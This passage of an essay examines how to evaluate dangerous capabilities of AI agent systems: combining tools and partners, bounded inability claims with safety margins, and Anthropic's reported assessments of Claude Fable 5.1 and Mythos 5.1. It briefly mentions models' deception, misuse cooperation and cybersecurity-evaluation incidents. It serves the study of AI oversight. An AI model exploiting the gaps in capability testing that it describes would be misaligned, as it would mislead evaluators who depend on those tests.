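The paper also reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded sequences of tool use contain a step that needs several inputs at once. An automatic rule identified many of these steps, and the records come from only two benchmarks. The figure suggests that combinations are common in ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

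The main limitation is that Spera takes the list of rules as given. With a complete list, a computer can quickly work out what any team of agents can reach. But an evaluator who already knew that reading records and sending messages can together cause a leak would have little need for the theorem. The difficult cases involve rules that nobody has written down, and Spera leaves open the problem of learning them from records of agents' behaviour.

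Spera concludes that testing components separately gives no formal guarantee about the whole. That is right if the tests are all an evaluator has. It doesn't follow that most combinations are dangerous, or that every claim about what a system cannot do fails. An evaluator may still conclude that the system cannot reach *f* if there is good reason to believe that no rule leads from the available parts to *f*. That reason has to come from knowing how the parts combine.

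### What one success proves

Showing that a system can do something takes less evidence than showing that no system can. If a model performs a dangerous task once in some harness, at least one system built on that model can do it, however many others fail. To show that no system built on the model can do it, an evaluator would have to cover every harness, tool and partner, because a single success in an untested combination would refute the claim.

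A success does not show that every system containing the model is capable. In the Minecraft results, agents that succeeded in 57 per cent of tasks when working alone succeeded in only 17 per cent when working in independent teams. The failure of a system therefore doesn't show that its parts are incapable, just as the failure of every part doesn't show that the system is incapable.

Some changes to a system cannot give it new abilities. For example, if a system cannot perform a task, it still cannot perform it after a developer adds a filter that can only block requests and responses. Adding a search tool, a longer memory or a second agent could make the task possible, because each could be the missing input to a rule.

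### A claim with stated limits

It might seem that nobody can ever establish an inability claim, since nobody can test every possible system. The best reply is to claim less. Like the supplier of a safety element out of context, a developer can write down what the claim assumes:

*With these tools, in these harnesses, with at most these partners and this budget, the agent succeeds in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts at these tasks.*

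Evaluators can test this claim because it covers a finite number of systems. Anyone who adds a tool or lets more agents communicate knows that the claim no longer applies and the tests need repeating.

Since the real system may still differ a little from the tested ones, the developer should also leave a safety margin. Suppose evaluators would consider an agent dangerous if it succeeded in half of its attempts, and the best result in testing was 10 per cent. If a better harness added 28 points, the largest gap Starace found, the result would be 38 per cent, still below the threshold. If it added 39 points, as the summarising part did for Qwen3.6, the result would be 49 per cent, leaving almost no margin. Neither figure is an upper limit on what a new harness could add, and both come from ordinary tasks, not dangerous ones.

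Testers can get a better margin by giving the agent more tools, time, attempts and partners than the product will allow, so that it is less likely to fail for trivial reasons. In Spera's model, a safe result would also cover every smaller system, because any part of a safe set of capabilities is also safe. But real agents sometimes do better with less. Extra partners made agents worse in Minecraft, and GPT did better on the command-line tasks with PI's lean harness than with more elaborate ones. Testers therefore need to try smaller systems too, and base the claim on the best result from any system they test.

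A limited claim also needs someone to enforce the limits. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict the tools, watch how agents communicate and test new versions of its harness. If customers reach the model over the internet and build their own harnesses, the developer controls much less. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as the makers of all five models in *MedicalHarness* did, anyone can put the model in any system, and the limits describe only how the model was tested.

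### How Anthropic words such claims

In its publications, Anthropic several times draws a conclusion about a system from a finding about a model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperating with misuse. It expected Fable 5 to be similar because both products use the same underlying model. The next versions also share a model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the document Anthropic published about its tests of them, describes Fable 5.1 as Mythos 5.1 with added classifiers, a kind of filter.

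If the classifiers only block things, it is safe to infer that Fable 5.1 cannot do anything Mythos 5.1 cannot do. Extending other findings about Mythos 5.1's behaviour to Fable 5.1 assumes that the classifiers make little difference, which is reasonable but needs its own evidence. It would be much less safe to reason in the same way from a model in a chat to an agent with new tools.

Anthropic has also made a claim about what a model cannot help people do. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* describes how the company asked whether Mythos 5.1 could let a well-resourced team do without the highly specialised experts needed to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that the model could not. This is a better question than whether the model could produce such a weapon alone, because it covers the model and a capable team together. MCNAIR notes that the assessment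 depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automatic test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of dates from May 2026. Tests with people can show what a real team would achieve, but they are hard to repeat whenever the tools or the harness change.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities before it releases a model. The third version, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the test report for Claude Mythos Preview.

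In the report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic makes a judgement of this broader kind. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer can raise a rating to reflect such incidents, but a buyer who wants to add a tool or a second agent still needs to know which systems the rating covers.
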